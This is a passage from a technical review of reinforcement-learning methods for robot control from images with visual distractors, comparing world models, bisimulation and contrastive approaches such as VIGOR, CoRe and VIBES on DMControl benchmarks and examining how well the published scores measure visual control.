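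VIGOR, the method of Park and colleagues, uses direct distances instead of contrastive losses. It builds on TD-MPC2, which tries out many action sequences in its world model, three steps ahead by default, and carries out the first action of the best one. VIGOR changes training in three ways:

1. It shifts every image slightly and blends a photograph into half of them.
2. It trains the world model to predict the representation of the next image without a photograph, even when the current image has one.
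3. It adds SODA's consistency loss between altered and unaltered versions of a frame.

For the first step of a prediction, the second change uses the loss

L = ‖d(z, a) − z′‖²

where d is the world model, z is the representation of an image that may contain a photograph, a is the action, and z′ is the representation of the next image without one. The model then feeds its own predictions back in for later steps, and each has to match the corresponding unaltered image.

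VIGOR averaged 823 on Cartpole Swingup and Reacher Easy when photographs were blended into only half the images. When every image received both a shift and a photograph, the average was 516, lower than the 690 from shifts alone. This is the same instability that strong augmentation causes in a critic, and VIGOR's remedy of keeping some ordinary images is similar to SVEA's. Without the second and third changes, VIGOR averaged 627.

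Park and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast when they argue that errors are more serious for world models, where they grow over the predicted steps, than for other methods, where they affect only one decision. A wrong action from any policy changes the robot's next state, and TD-MPC2 makes a new plan from a new image at every step. VIGOR's changes also raised DreamerV3's average from 635 to 768, even though DreamerV3 doesn't plan ahead at test time. Errors could still build up in DreamerV3, though, because it carries a memory from frame to frame.

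### VIGOR's seven types of distraction

Park and colleagues trained each method ten times on the clean scenes. The table gives their main DMControl score, the average return over all the tests.

| Method | Uses a world model | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Yes | 778 |
| SRM | No | 752 |
| SVEA | No | 726 |
| SimGRL | No | 710 |
| HRSSM | Yes | 663 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 635 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626 |
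| Dr. G | Yes | 624 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 599 |

SRM augments images by removing random parts of their frequency spectrum. SimGRL combines overlaid photographs with a different way of stacking frames. HRSSM is a version of DreamerV3 that uses bisimulation.

The average weights lighting heavily, because three of the seven types change the light's position, colour or movement. The other four change the robot's colour, the background's colour, the background video and where the camera points. VIGOR came first or close to first on every type except background video. SimGRL did best on the hard videos, at about 0.79 on a normalised scale. TD-MPC2 scored about 0.05 on those videos and about 0.32 on both hard background colours and hard light colours.

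The choice of augmentation affects which changes a VIGOR policy can handle. The version with random convolution coped with new colours but not with changes in the content or layout of the scene, and it did worse than the original version with photographs. Park and colleagues nonetheless describe VIGOR's robustness as independent of the augmentation, because versions with random convolution or SRM also did well on three tasks.

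Returns fell sharply for all methods in an additional test that rotated the camera by up to 27° on the easy level and 72° on the hard one. None of the policies had trained with rotated images. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since the robot was sometimes completely out of view.

### Scores on video_hard

The table below compares methods on DMControl-GB's video_hard test. Zhang and colleagues reran DrQ, SODA, SVEA and SGQN alongside SMG, with four runs of 500,000 steps per method (250,000 on Walker Stand). Fang and colleagues list the same scores for these methods and add PAD, SimGRL, FTR and ACO-MoE. Their own ACO-MoE results come from five runs, with a million steps of policy training.

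Neither comparison included PIE-G or Dr. G, so their scores come from their own papers. Both were trained for 500,000 steps, and Dr. G's scores are averages of three runs.

| Method | Cartpole Swingup | Finger Spin | Walker Stand | Walker Walk | Cheetah Run | Average | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 168 | 54 | 278 | 110 | 38 | 130 | None |
| PAD | 79 | 1 | 802 | 26 | 7 | 183 | Test-time images, no rewards |
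| SODA | 346 | 310 | 406 | 175 | 118 | 271 | Photographs |
| SVEA | 510 | 353 | 814 | 348 | 105 | 426 | Photographs |
| PIE-G | 401 | 762 | 852 | 600 | 154 | 554 | ImageNet weights, images for augmentation |
| SimGRL | 579 | 352 | 932 | 734 | 221 | 564 | Photographs |
| SGQN | 599 | 710 | 870 | 634 | 135 | 590 | Photographs |
| SMG | 764 | 910 | 955 | 814 | 303 | 749 | Photographs, preset mask size |
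| FTR | 646 | 904 | 912 | 900 | 446 | 762 | Segmentation model, test-time data |
| ACO-MoE | 845 | 490 | 971 | 920 | 761 | 797 | Segmentation labels, frames with the test's type of distraction |
| Dr. G | 545 | – | – | 782 | 489 | – | Photographs |

The same baseline can get very different scores in different papers. SODA's return on Walker Walk is 175 in the table but 381 in *Dream to Generalize*. On Cartpole Swingup, SVEA scored 510 for Zhang and colleagues and 393 for Yuan and colleagues. Averages can hide such differences. Over the five tasks, SVEA averaged 426 for Zhang and colleagues and 409 for Yuan and colleagues, and DrQ averaged 130 and 127. That agreement makes PIE-G's place in the table more credible, but not Dr. G's.

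Several differences in set-up could be responsible. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 64 images for every method, regardless of the batch sizes in the original papers. The test videos may also differ. *MaDi* reports 100 videos in video_hard and 10 in video_easy, while *Dream to Generalize* reports using videos from RealEstate10K and Kinetics400. Scores also vary by chance. ACO-MoE scored 845 on Cartpole Swingup in Fang and colleagues' main comparison and 700 in their ablation experiments. A 50-point gap between two methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

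### What a ranking means when the outside help differs

SODA, SVEA, SGQN and SMG all use photographs, but their average scores range from 271 to 749. The scores all come from the same paper, so the gap reflects how each method uses the photographs much more than how much extra help it gets.

The comparison between SMG and ACO-MoE is less informative. ACO-MoE leads by 48 points on average, but is 458 points ahead on Cheetah Run and 420 behind on Finger Spin. Without Cheetah Run, SMG would lead 861 to 807. Much of these differences comes from the underlying policies. ACO-MoE's policy scores only 543 on Finger Spin with clean images, so better cleaning couldn't bring it close to SMG's 910. SMG scores only 348 on Cheetah Run even in the easier video test.

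Somebody who needs a working robot can treat outside help as part of the method, as long as the same help is available for the real task. ImageNet weights are easy to obtain and were not chosen with the test in mind. Photographs somewhat resemble the test videos. ACO-MoE's paired frames contain the same type of distraction as the test, so its score measures how well it handles a known problem. FTR needs time in the new environment before it works well.

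Finding out which training method best ignores distractors requires giving each method the same help. Comparisons within one paper come closer to this, but they can still be uneven. Fang and colleagues trained four general image-restoration networks on the same VDCS pairs as ACO-MoE and connected them to the same policy. The best of the four averaged 547, compared with 760 for ACO-MoE. But the policy had trained on images of robots against a black background, and only ACO-MoE supplied images of that kind. Adding the same mask to the other networks would show how much of the gap comes from image restoration rather than masking.

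Segmentation labels also change the problem, because a description such as "orange stick figure" specifies which part of the image matters, whereas MaDi has to learn this from the reward. This would matter if the background predicted the right action. In the earlier example of the robot and the coloured wall, hiding the wall would increase the critic's error, so MaDi's training would tend to leave it visible, unless augmentation disguised the colour. A mask that covers everything except the robot and its target would remove the wall no matter how well the wall predicted the reward. The video_hard test can't reveal this difference, because its videos have no link to the right action.

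## Trained among distractors: world models and bisimulation

When distractors are present throughout training, a policy can learn to ignore them. Stone and colleagues found that the methods of 2021 mostly failed to do so when the camera, colours and background varied together. SAC with random cropping (RAD) averaged 836 over the six tasks of the Distracting Control Suite without distractors, but with moving distractors it averaged 270 on the easy tier and 89 on the medium tier.

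The medium score is close to that of a policy that can't see the robot. Stone and colleagues ran a "blind" baseline with the camera turned backwards, and the ordinary policies barely outperformed it. Random cropping raised SAC's average from 265 to 836 on the clean scenes, but only from 86 to 89 here. On Walker Walk, SAC with cropping scored 31, less than a fifth of what a walker receives for standing still.

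### How distractors combine

Stone and colleagues also trained and tested policies with one type of distractor at a time. QT-Opt with RAD averaged 820 on the clean scenes. At the strength of the easy tier, it kept 80% of that score with a moving camera, 97% with changing colours and 87% with video backgrounds. If each distractor took away its share independently, the policy would keep

0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 = 0.68

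of its clean score when all three were present, or about 554 points. It actually scored 343, or 42%. On the medium tier, the same calculation predicts 39%, and the policy kept 13%. The combined score was below the product in all 16 cases that Stone and colleagues report, which cover four algorithms, two tiers, and still or moving distractors.

Stone and colleagues did not test why this happens. One possible reason is that each distractor removes a cue that helps with the others. An encoder can find the robot in front of any video by its colour if that colour is fixed, or by its usual place in the image if the camera is still, but neither cue works once everything varies. Multiplication is only a reference point, since separate difficulties don't have to multiply, but the gap is large enough that good results on single distractors are a poor guide to performance on a combination.

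Policies trained among distractors coped far better with new backgrounds than policies trained on clean scenes, and somewhat better with camera changes, but hardly any better with colour changes. In these single-distractor tests, scores were higher when the camera or background video moved than when it stayed still, perhaps because movement gave the policy a new variation in every frame instead of one per episode.

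As Stone and colleagues increased the number of background videos used in training towards 60, the return on those videos fell. The return on 30 new videos rose at first and then levelled off. Beyond that point, extra training videos made the task harder to learn without making the policies any better at ignoring new backgrounds.

### Why reconstruction favours the background

A world model might seem well suited to this problem, because it learns from every image and not only from rewards. But Dreamer, one of the best-known families of world models, does badly among moving distractors. At each step, Dreamer predicts its next representation from the previous one and the action. This prediction is called the prior. It then corrects the prediction with the new image, which gives the posterior. Leaving out a term for predicting the end of an episode, DreamerV3 minimises

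loss = image error + reward error + β × KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The KL divergence measures how far the correction moved the prediction, and β is a weight. The image error measures how well the model can rebuild the frame from its representation, and it counts every pixel equally.

Suppose a walker's lower leg covers 40 pixels of a 64 × 64 frame and the background covers 3,800. A model that draws the leg in completely the wrong place gets about 80 pixels wrong. If each is off by 100 brightness levels, the squared error is 80 × 100² = 800,000. A model that draws the leg perfectly but gets every background pixel wrong by only 15 levels has a squared error of 3,800 × 15² = 855,000, so the model that misplaces the leg has the lower loss.

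Freed and colleagues point out that Dreamer assumes its current representation contains everything from earlier frames that could help predict the current image. When a video plays in the background, the representation therefore has to retain information about the video as well as the robot.

*Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of image reconstruction. On the medium tier with moving distractors, a recurrent version of SAC that also learned to predict its own next representation averaged 244. When the agent also had to reconstruct the image, its average fell to 147.

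In *STARWM*, Zhang and colleagues built a simple environment to examine what DreamerV3 stores. A coloured shape jumps to a random position at every step in front of a video, while actions control the shape's form, size and colour. DreamerV3's representation contained the position almost exactly, although the position is useless for predicting anything later. After 15 steps of imagined prediction, the representation had lost most of its information about the shape's form.

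Reconstruction can still work if the background doesn't move and the model is large enough. Freed and colleagues tested two robot-arm tasks from Realistic ManiSkill, which uses a different simulator from MuJoCo and puts one of 88 indoor scenes behind the arm in each episode. A DreamerV3 model with 10.5 million weights scored 607 at lifting a cube and 851 at turning a tap, while a version with 0.7 million weights scored 435 and 105. The larger model apparently had enough capacity to represent both the arm and the scenery, and because the scene was still, it didn't have to predict the next frame of a video.

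### Separate representations and limits on information

One remedy lets the model reconstruct the background but keeps the result away from the policy. TIA learns a task representation and a distractor representation, which together have to rebuild the image. The policy receives only the task representation. Without the terms that train each part to predict its own future, the main loss is

loss = image error (both) + reward error (task) − λ × reward error (distractor)

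Because of the minus sign, training makes the distractor representation as useless as possible for predicting reward, so any information about reward has to go into the task representation.

This would backfire with a planted correlation. In the earlier example of the robot and the coloured wall, the colour helps predict which action will earn reward, so the loss would tend to move the colour into the policy's representation. TIA also assumes that the robot and the distractors evolve independently, which is false for a shadow that follows the robot. According to Freed and colleagues, TIA's developers consider this assumption too strong.

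Denoised MDPs classify information by whether the robot can control it and whether it matters for reward. The policy receives only information that meets both conditions. Dropping an uncontrollable feature is safe if the feature adds the same amount to the reward whatever the robot does. Dropping a target that the robot has to reach isn't safe, because the reward depends on the robot's position relative to the target. A model has to treat the robot and the target as one unit to avoid losing the target.

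RePo, the method of Zhu and colleagues, drops image reconstruction and limits how much the model can learn from each image:

maximise the accuracy of reward prediction, subject to KL(posterior ‖ prior) ≤ ε

Suppose the model predicts a knee angle of 30° with a standard deviation of 2°, and the image changes its estimate to 32° with the same standard deviation. The KL divergence is 2² / (2 × 2²) = 0.5. A background feature that jumps by five standard deviations has a divergence of 5² / 2 = 12.5, so storing it uses much more of the allowed divergence. A video that the model can predict well adds little divergence, so the limit alone wouldn't remove it, but RePo's objective doesn't reward keeping it either. RePo depends on rewards to identify what matters, so it has little to learn from when rewards are rare.

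### Distances based on rewards and futures

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) turns a bisimulation metric into a training loss. For two frames with representations z₁ and z₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂, the loss is

loss = (‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ × W)²

where W is the distance between the predicted distributions of the next representations. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, W is 1 and γ is 0.99, the encoder should place the two frames 0.3 + 0.99 = 1.29 apart. Two frames that differ only in the background should end up at the same point, as in exact bisimulation.

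In practice, DBC measures W in the representation it is still learning. Early in training, that representation may contain the background video, so the model predicts different futures for two frames that differ only in the background. The target distance is then above zero, and the loss trains the encoder to preserve a difference it should remove. Freed and colleagues attribute DBC's poor results on new distractors to its use of ordinary distance between representations instead of true bisimulation distance.

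HRSSM adds a bisimulation loss to DreamerV3 and hides patches of the images across space and time. Freed and colleagues report that neither technique was enough alone in HRSSM's own analysis. Hiding patches can remove details that the task requires, and the bisimulation loss depends on an accurate dynamics model.

### Matching predictions to images

CoRe, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, replaces reconstruction with a matching task. Its world model predicts the next image's encoding before it receives the image. The loss trains the model to match this prediction to the correct image among 1,024 candidates (32 sequences of 32 frames). Dr. G uses a similar loss but also blends photographs into the images, which CoRe doesn't do. CoRe also learns to predict rewards and to infer actions from successive representations.

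In theory, a video that plays in order could cause trouble by helping with the matching. Srivastava and colleagues argue that CoRe's recurrent network prevents this. The network's internal state changes only slightly at each step, so its predictions for neighbouring frames are similar, and the model has to learn to tell apart frames from the same episode. A still background doesn't help with this, but a moving one still could. Their experiments support the importance of recurrence, since a version with three stacked frames instead of a recurrent network performed much worse, even though its training batches also contained neighbouring frames.

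The table shows averages with moving distractors. All columns are for 500,000 environment steps except the last.

| Tier | SAC + RAD | Recurrent SAC + RAD | CURL | CoRe | CoRe, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 836 | 815 | 859 | 853 | 879 |
| Easy | 270 | 275 | 391 | 586 | 722 |
| Medium | 89 | 198 | 223 | 480 | 684 |
| Hard | – | 138 | 95 | 307 | 467 |

CoRe's advantage is much larger with distractors than without, so a generally better learning algorithm doesn't fully explain it. Neither recurrence nor matching is enough alone. CURL matches two crops of the same image but doesn't learn to predict the next image. A recurrent version of it averaged 232 on the medium tier, less than half of CoRe's 480.

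CoRe also gained more from extra training videos than the methods that Stone and colleagues tested. Srivastava and colleagues varied only the background and tested on 30 new videos. With 60 training videos instead of 2, CoRe's average rose from 665 to 855, about the same as on clean scenes, while CURL's fell from 593 to 525. PSE, a relative of bisimulation that compares future actions instead of rewards, scored 734 with 2 videos, higher than CoRe, but didn't improve with 60. Whether performance levels off as backgrounds are added, as Stone and colleagues found, therefore depends on the algorithm.

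### The adversary in VIBES

VIBES, the method that Freed and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps most of Dreamer but replaces image reconstruction with a test for missing information. A dynamics model predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. A second network, the adversary, makes the same prediction but also sees all the earlier images and actions. If the adversary does better, the current representation has left out something useful. Training maximises

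log p(next z | z, action) − log q(next z | full history) + log p(reward | z, action)

summed over the steps, where z is the representation, p is the model's probability density and q is the adversary's. The adversary trains separately to make its own predictions as accurate as possible.

In Walker Walk, the reward depends on speed, so the reward term requires z to contain the speed. The next speed depends on how the legs push against the ground. If z leaves out the legs, the adversary can use the images to predict the next speed better than the dynamics model can. Suppose the dynamics model assigns a density of 2 to the actual next representation and the adversary assigns 8. The first two terms then sum to log 2 − log 8 = −1.39. The encoder can remove this penalty by including the legs in z.

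The video behind the walker doesn't create such a penalty. If z leaves out the video, so does the next z, and access to the video doesn't help the adversary predict the next z. But these terms don't force the encoder to drop video information that z already contains. VIBES relies on the noisy bottleneck described in the theory section for that.

Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter least when the physics is deterministic and the images show everything relevant. The full history then determines the encoder's next output except for its fixed random noise, so the adversary's best possible score is constant. DMControl's physics is deterministic, but low resolution, camera movement and busy backgrounds can hide parts of the robot. The adversary also adds computation to training, since it has 1.87 million weights, more than the rest of the model combined.

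### Scores on the easy tier

Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with ten other methods on the easy tier, with all three distractors moving and 500,000 environment steps of training. They also tested two variants of VIBES, one without the adversary and one that reconstructs images instead. The averages below have 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Average | Ball in Cup Catch | Cartpole Swingup | Cheetah Run | Finger Spin | Reacher Easy | Walker Walk |
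|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES, no adversary | 606 ± 27 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES, reconstruction | 417 ± 49 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
| CURL | 391 ± 22 | 102 | 432 | 233 | 648 | 253 | 678 |
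| QT-Opt + RAD | 343 ± 43 | 490 | 467 | 170 | 393 | 428 | 109 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| Recurrent SAC + RAD | 275 ± 25 | 181 | 465 | 292 | 86 | 145 | 482 |
| SAC + RAD | 270 ± 55 | 366 | 297 | 198 | 338 | 173 | 249 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 265 ± 25 | 395 | 431 | 126 | 203 | 343 | 91 |
| SAR | 173 ± 17 | 286 | 351 | 240 | 14 | 108 | 36 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |

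VIBES has the highest average, and its lead over HRSSM is statistically significant (p = 0.022). But Reacher Easy is the only task on which the two differ significantly, and it accounts for more than half of the gap between their averages. Without it, VIBES would average 655, CoRe 635 and HRSSM 599. CoRe is significantly better than VIBES on Walker Walk. Results varied a lot between runs, with intervals of ±247 for HRSSM on Ball in Cup Catch and ±167 for VIBES on Finger Spin.

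Comparing the versions of VIBES is more informative about the objective, because they share most of their design. Removing the adversary lowered the average by 95 points, with significant drops on Ball in Cup Catch and Cheetah Run. Switching to reconstruction lowered it by 284 points. But reconstruction hardly affected Cheetah Run, and it scored higher than the full method on Walker Walk, though not significantly.

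Freed and colleagues leave open why reconstruction does well on some tasks. Body size may be part of the reason. The walker and cheetah cover many pixels, so reconstruction has to represent them fairly well, while a small ball contributes very little to the image error. The benchmark's opaque floor also hides part of the video in the walker and cheetah tasks. Testing all tasks with video covering the same share of the image would help separate these explanations.

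DBC's average of 68 is lower than the 98 that Stone and colleagues report for SAC without cropping. Freed and colleagues ran DBC, SAR, HRSSM and DreamerV3 themselves and took the other baselines from earlier papers. The original DBC tests used driving videos behind the robot and kept the camera and colours fixed. DBC did much worse when Srivastava and colleagues switched to DAVIS videos. Its score here shows that DBC as published doesn't cope with this benchmark, but it doesn't show that every method based on bisimulation distances would fail, since HRSSM uses them too.

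### Were the test videos new?

Freed and colleagues state that all methods in their comparison faced held-out background videos. This is true of their own runs, which used four DAVIS training videos and four from the validation set. It also appears to be true of the scores from Srivastava and colleagues, since the benchmark version Apple released with CoRe specifies a separate number of validation videos, four for the easy tier and eight for the medium tier.

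It is probably not true of the three rows that came from Stone and colleagues: SAC + RAD, QT-Opt + RAD and QT-Opt + DrQ. Their paper describes no separate test videos for the easy and medium tiers, and the settings from Google Research give one video count per tier, with no separate count for testing. This isn't proof, because a researcher could have chosen different videos when running the tests.

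If those three methods were tested on their training videos, they had an easier test than the others, and VIBES would probably lead them by more in a fair comparison. The ranking of VIBES, HRSSM and CoRe doesn't depend on these rows, but those methods were tested on only four new videos, a small sample of possible backgrounds.

### A target that no action moves

In Reacher Easy, the arm's target appears in a new place in each episode and stays there whatever the arm does. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods fail on this task because they focus on what the robot controls and discard information about the target. VIBES has to predict reward, which requires information about the target.

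As in the earlier robot hand example, predicting the immediate reward wouldn't be enough, but VIBES also has to predict its next representation. If that representation must show whether the tip has reached the target, the current one needs to contain the target's position relative to the tip. The adversary doesn't seem necessary for this, since VIBES scored 925 without it and 930 with it.

To see what the representations contained, Freed and colleagues recorded ten Reacher Easy trajectories and rendered each in front of ten videos. The representations changed with the arm and target but hardly at all with the video. In another test, they searched the training data for the most similar representations. The matches had different backgrounds but similar positions of the arm relative to the target, sometimes with the whole arrangement rotated. This makes sense because rotating the arm and target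 together doesn't change which joint movements are best.

CoRe's matching loss encourages the model to drop the target, because something that stays the same throughout an episode doesn't help tell its frames apart. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by taking the incorrect candidates only from the same sequence. Performance fell on Reacher Easy but improved or stayed the same on the other tasks. Frames from other episodes are useful in Reacher Easy because their targets are in different places.

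This can't fully explain CoRe's score of 340 in the main comparison. CoRe scored 846 on Reacher Easy without distractors. When only the background varied, it scored 843 with 60 training videos and 610 with 2. It used the same matching loss each time, so it evidently can keep the target. The small number of videos, along with the camera and colour changes, probably made that harder. Longer training raised its score on the medium tier from 445 to 801.

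### Videos in order and shuffled

STARWM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps reconstruction but gives the world model only the parts of the image that an attention module selects. A separate network processes the rest of the image for reconstruction, and the policy never receives its output. The reconstruction error is blocked from training the attention module, so a large background can't attract attention just because it covers many pixels.

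Two other losses train the attention module. One requires it to select features that reveal the robot's action. The other requires features from consecutive frames to be more similar than features from randomly chosen frames, which mostly come from other episodes. A variant, STARWM-R, also trains the attention module to predict reward.

When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the frames of the background video, STARWM scored highest on five of the six tasks. With the video in order, R2-Dreamer, a world model without reconstruction, did best on most tasks. Consecutive shuffled frames have nothing in common, so STARWM's similarity loss doesn't favor them. A normal video changes gradually and differs between episodes, so the loss can lead the model to track it.

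Two tasks show the effect on objects that the robot doesn't directly control. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Task | Video order | STARWM | STARWM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Shuffled | 690 | 657 |
| Reacher | Normal | 391 | 789 |
| Ball in Cup | Shuffled | 98 | 303 |
| Ball in Cup | Normal | 114 | 304 |

STARWM tracked Reacher's target when the background video's frames were shuffled, because the target was then the main background feature that stayed the same within an episode. With a normal video, other features also stayed the same and competed with the target, and the return fell to 391. Adding reward prediction raised it to 789.

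In Ball in Cup, the ball hangs from a string and moves when the cup pulls it. Its position neither stays constant through the episode nor directly reveals the latest action, so STARWM did badly with both kinds of video. Reward prediction helped, but the return stayed near 300. The ball's size may also have limited the score, because the attention module divides the image into only 8 × 8 regions, which Zhang and colleagues say can be too coarse for very small objects.

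## Control experiments on what the scores measure

A policy can achieve a reasonable return while hardly using its camera, and a method can outperform others for reasons unrelated to the component its developers credit. Returns alone don't show either problem. Researchers have tested for the first by removing the useful image, and for the second by removing components one at a time or measuring the encoder directly.

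### Noise in place of the image

When Zhang and colleagues put driving videos behind the four robots of PixelMuJoCo, returns fell only a little. They suspected that the policies weren't using the images at all. To test this, they replaced the whole image with random noise and again trained PPO and A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that, like PPO, learns only from its current policy's experience. Although the noise contained no information about the robot, both algorithms learned policies as good as those trained on real images.

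Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policies are open-loop, meaning that they choose actions without feedback from the body. A policy trained on noise may be even more limited. The network has no memory, and noise carries no information about the time, so the policy can't follow a timed sequence of movements. It can only learn to favour certain joint torques, the same ones at every step. A policy that receives images of the robot ought to do much better, but PPO and A2C did no better with real images than with noise, which suggests that they never learned to use the images. Zhang and colleagues likewise suspect that training got stuck in a poor local optimum.

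The test therefore undermines these algorithms' scores on the four tasks as evidence of visual control, but it doesn't prove that the tasks need no vision. It also explains why the videos did so little harm, since a video can't distract a policy that ignores the image. In 16 Atari games, where a player must react to events on the screen, background videos had much larger effects, and in some games the policies failed completely.

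### A camera turned backwards

Stone and colleagues ran a similar check on the Distracting Control Suite, using the backward-facing camera described earlier. On the medium tier with all distractors moving, their six algorithm variants had average scores between 86 and 103 when the camera faced the robot, barely more than the blind policies.

The blind score is available only as an average over the six tasks. For individual tasks, the effect of random cropping hints at whether the policy used the image, because cropping can't help a policy that gets no useful information from it. On Cartpole Swingup, cropping raised QT-Opt's return from 165 to 241, so the policy probably still got some information from the image. On Walker Walk, cropping lowered the return from 112 to 64. On Finger Spin, it raised the return from 90 to 234 when the distractors stayed still, but made little difference when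 they moved (28 without cropping and 25 with it).

A blind score also gives a better zero point for measuring how much performance survives:

share kept = (distracted return − blind return) / (clean return − blind return)

Suppose a policy scores 840 on the clean scene and 100 with distractors, while a blind policy scores 80. With distractors, the first policy keeps 12% of its return but only about 3% (20 / 760) of its advantage over the blind policy.

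The blind test casts doubt on the 2021 medium-tier scores, but not on the tasks themselves. With cropping, the same algorithms averaged at least 801 on clean scenes, and CoRe later averaged 684 on the medium tier after a million steps, both far above the blind policies' scores.

Vision matters most clearly in Reacher Easy, because the target is placed randomly and an arm that can't see it can't know where to go. VIBES's return of 930 on the easy tier therefore can't come from a memorised movement. It is less clear that Cheetah Run needs vision, because the body always runs in the same direction over an even floor and a repeated movement might carry it some way. The similar HalfCheetah was also one of the tasks in which noise worked as well as images. Only a blind run on each task would show how much of a score depends on vision.

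### What the added losses contribute

Most methods for training among distractors add losses to a standard algorithm, and it is often unclear which of them help. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) started from a simple baseline, SAC with two added losses, and trained it on six DMControl tasks with natural videos in the background. One loss trains the encoder so that its representation predicts the reward, and the other so that it predicts the next representation. The baseline used no augmentation, reconstruction or bisimulation metric, yet it did better on average than Dreamer and TIA.

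Performance collapsed without reward prediction. An encoder trained without it can make the next representation perfectly predictable by giving the same output for every image. Removing the loss for predicting the next representation caused only a slight drop on most tasks, with the largest on Cartpole Swingup.

Tomar and colleagues then tried more elaborate components. Adding image reconstruction lowered the score, and so did replacing next-representation prediction with a contrastive loss. Their baseline also beat DBC, which they describe as similar to the baseline plus a metric loss. The comparison with DBC wasn't a clean ablation, because they took DBC's scores from its original paper and the two methods also differ in their transition models.

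They also asked why random cropping works. In DMControl the robot is usually in the middle of the frame, so cropping removes only background. To test whether this matters, they moved the robot off-centre or zoomed out. The table shows normalised scores averaged over Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, with flipped images for comparison.

| Camera | RAD with cropping | RAD with flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.27 ± 0.08 |
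| Robot off-centre | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| Zoomed out | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

Tomar and colleagues describe the fall with cropping as drastic and attribute most of the benefit of augmentation to the centred camera. The results fit their explanation, but the uncertainties are too large to support such a strong conclusion. Cropping also speeds up learning in scenes with a plain background, where there are no distractors to remove.

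The simple baseline is weaker when rewards are rare, because the reward loss then gives the encoder little to learn from. Rewards are rare in Ball in Cup Catch, where Tomar and colleagues found that reconstructing only the task-relevant objects, on a black background, was enough for good performance, though this requires knowing which objects are relevant.

*Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) tested self-supervised losses, which need no labels, on ordinary tasks by adding them to SAC and to an algorithm for Atari games. The losses included contrastive learning, reconstruction, detecting whether an image had been rotated, and nine ways of predicting actions, rewards or representations from one another. With the same data and augmentation, no single loss meaningfully improved on augmentation alone across environments.

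They then searched automatically for the best combination of loss weights and augmentation strength. The program scored each candidate by training agents with five random seeds. The best combinations did not beat well-designed augmentation by a meaningful margin. The search also covered the balance between the added losses and SAC's own, so poorly chosen weights are unlikely to explain this result.

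Later work with distractors qualifies this result. VIBES does much better with its own objective than with reconstruction, and SMG loses more than half its score without its consistency loss. An added loss may therefore contribute little on a clean scene but a lot when the background changes. But neither result shows that a complicated loss is necessary, because neither study compared its method with a well-tuned version of Tomar and colleagues' baseline.

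### Testing bisimulation methods in 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues ran the broadest check of methods based on bisimulation and related distances. They compared five of these methods (DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two baselines that learn no such distance, plain SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP adds the same two kinds of prediction as Tomar and colleagues' baseline. Luo and colleagues call one of these, the prediction of the next representation, self-prediction.

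| Input | Noise | Tasks × noise settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Extra coordinates of random noise | 20 × 10 | 200 |
| State variables | Random noise mixed into every coordinate | 6 × 5 | 30 |
| Images | Same backgrounds in training and test | 14 × 6 | 84 |
| Images | Held-out backgrounds at test | 14 × 4 | 56 |

All the tasks come from DMControl. Luo and colleagues trained each method for about 2 million steps, with 12 runs per configuration for state-variable inputs and 5 for image inputs.

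The image experiments used a clean background, grayscale or colour photographs, grayscale or colour videos, and noise drawn independently for every background pixel at every step. Grayscale video, the usual test in earlier papers on bisimulation, was not much harder than the clean background for SAC or DeepMDP. This fits the earlier point that an encoder can filter out grey backgrounds by colour alone, without a bisimulation loss.

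Independent pixel noise was the hardest background of the six, but Luo and colleagues do not determine why. One possibility is that each noisy pixel differs sharply from its neighbours, so the small filters in the encoder's first layer respond strongly everywhere and the robot's outline no longer stands out. A natural video has smooth areas that leave much of the outline visible. Unpredictable noise may be easy for a world model to leave out of its predictions, but the encoder still has to detect the robot against it.

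RAP did best on most image tasks, and SimSR did best on most tasks with state variables. DBC, the bisimulation method that other papers most often use for comparison, did worst overall, so beating it is weak evidence that a method works well. SAC and DeepMDP did well enough that Luo and colleagues think earlier papers overlooked them. Each method kept its published settings, which its developers had mostly tuned on clean or grayscale backgrounds, so retuning for the harder noise could change the ranking.

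Scores dropped much more on held-out backgrounds with colour videos than with grayscale ones. All methods also did badly on new photographs. They had been trained with a single fixed photograph behind the robot, which exposed the encoder to no more background changes than clean training.

In the two tests with state variables, the effect of noise depended on how it was added. When noise fills extra coordinates, the first layer can ignore it by setting their weights to zero, and raising the number of noisy coordinates from 2 to 128 lowered returns only moderately. The harder version joins the state and noise into one vector and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix. For example, if the state is 2 and the noise is 10, the policy might receive their sum and difference, 12 and −8, and would have to add these and halve the result to recover the state. The encoder has to learn a rule like this,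 and all methods did much worse as the noise grew stronger.

### Normalisation

Luo and colleagues next investigated why SimSR did well with state variables. SimSR scales every representation to length 1 and DBC-normed limits the size of its representations, but the other methods had no normalisation in these tests. Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a representation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. For example, it turns (2, 4, 6) into about (−1.2, 0, 1.2). The table shows the published returns averaged over six tasks with noisy state variables.

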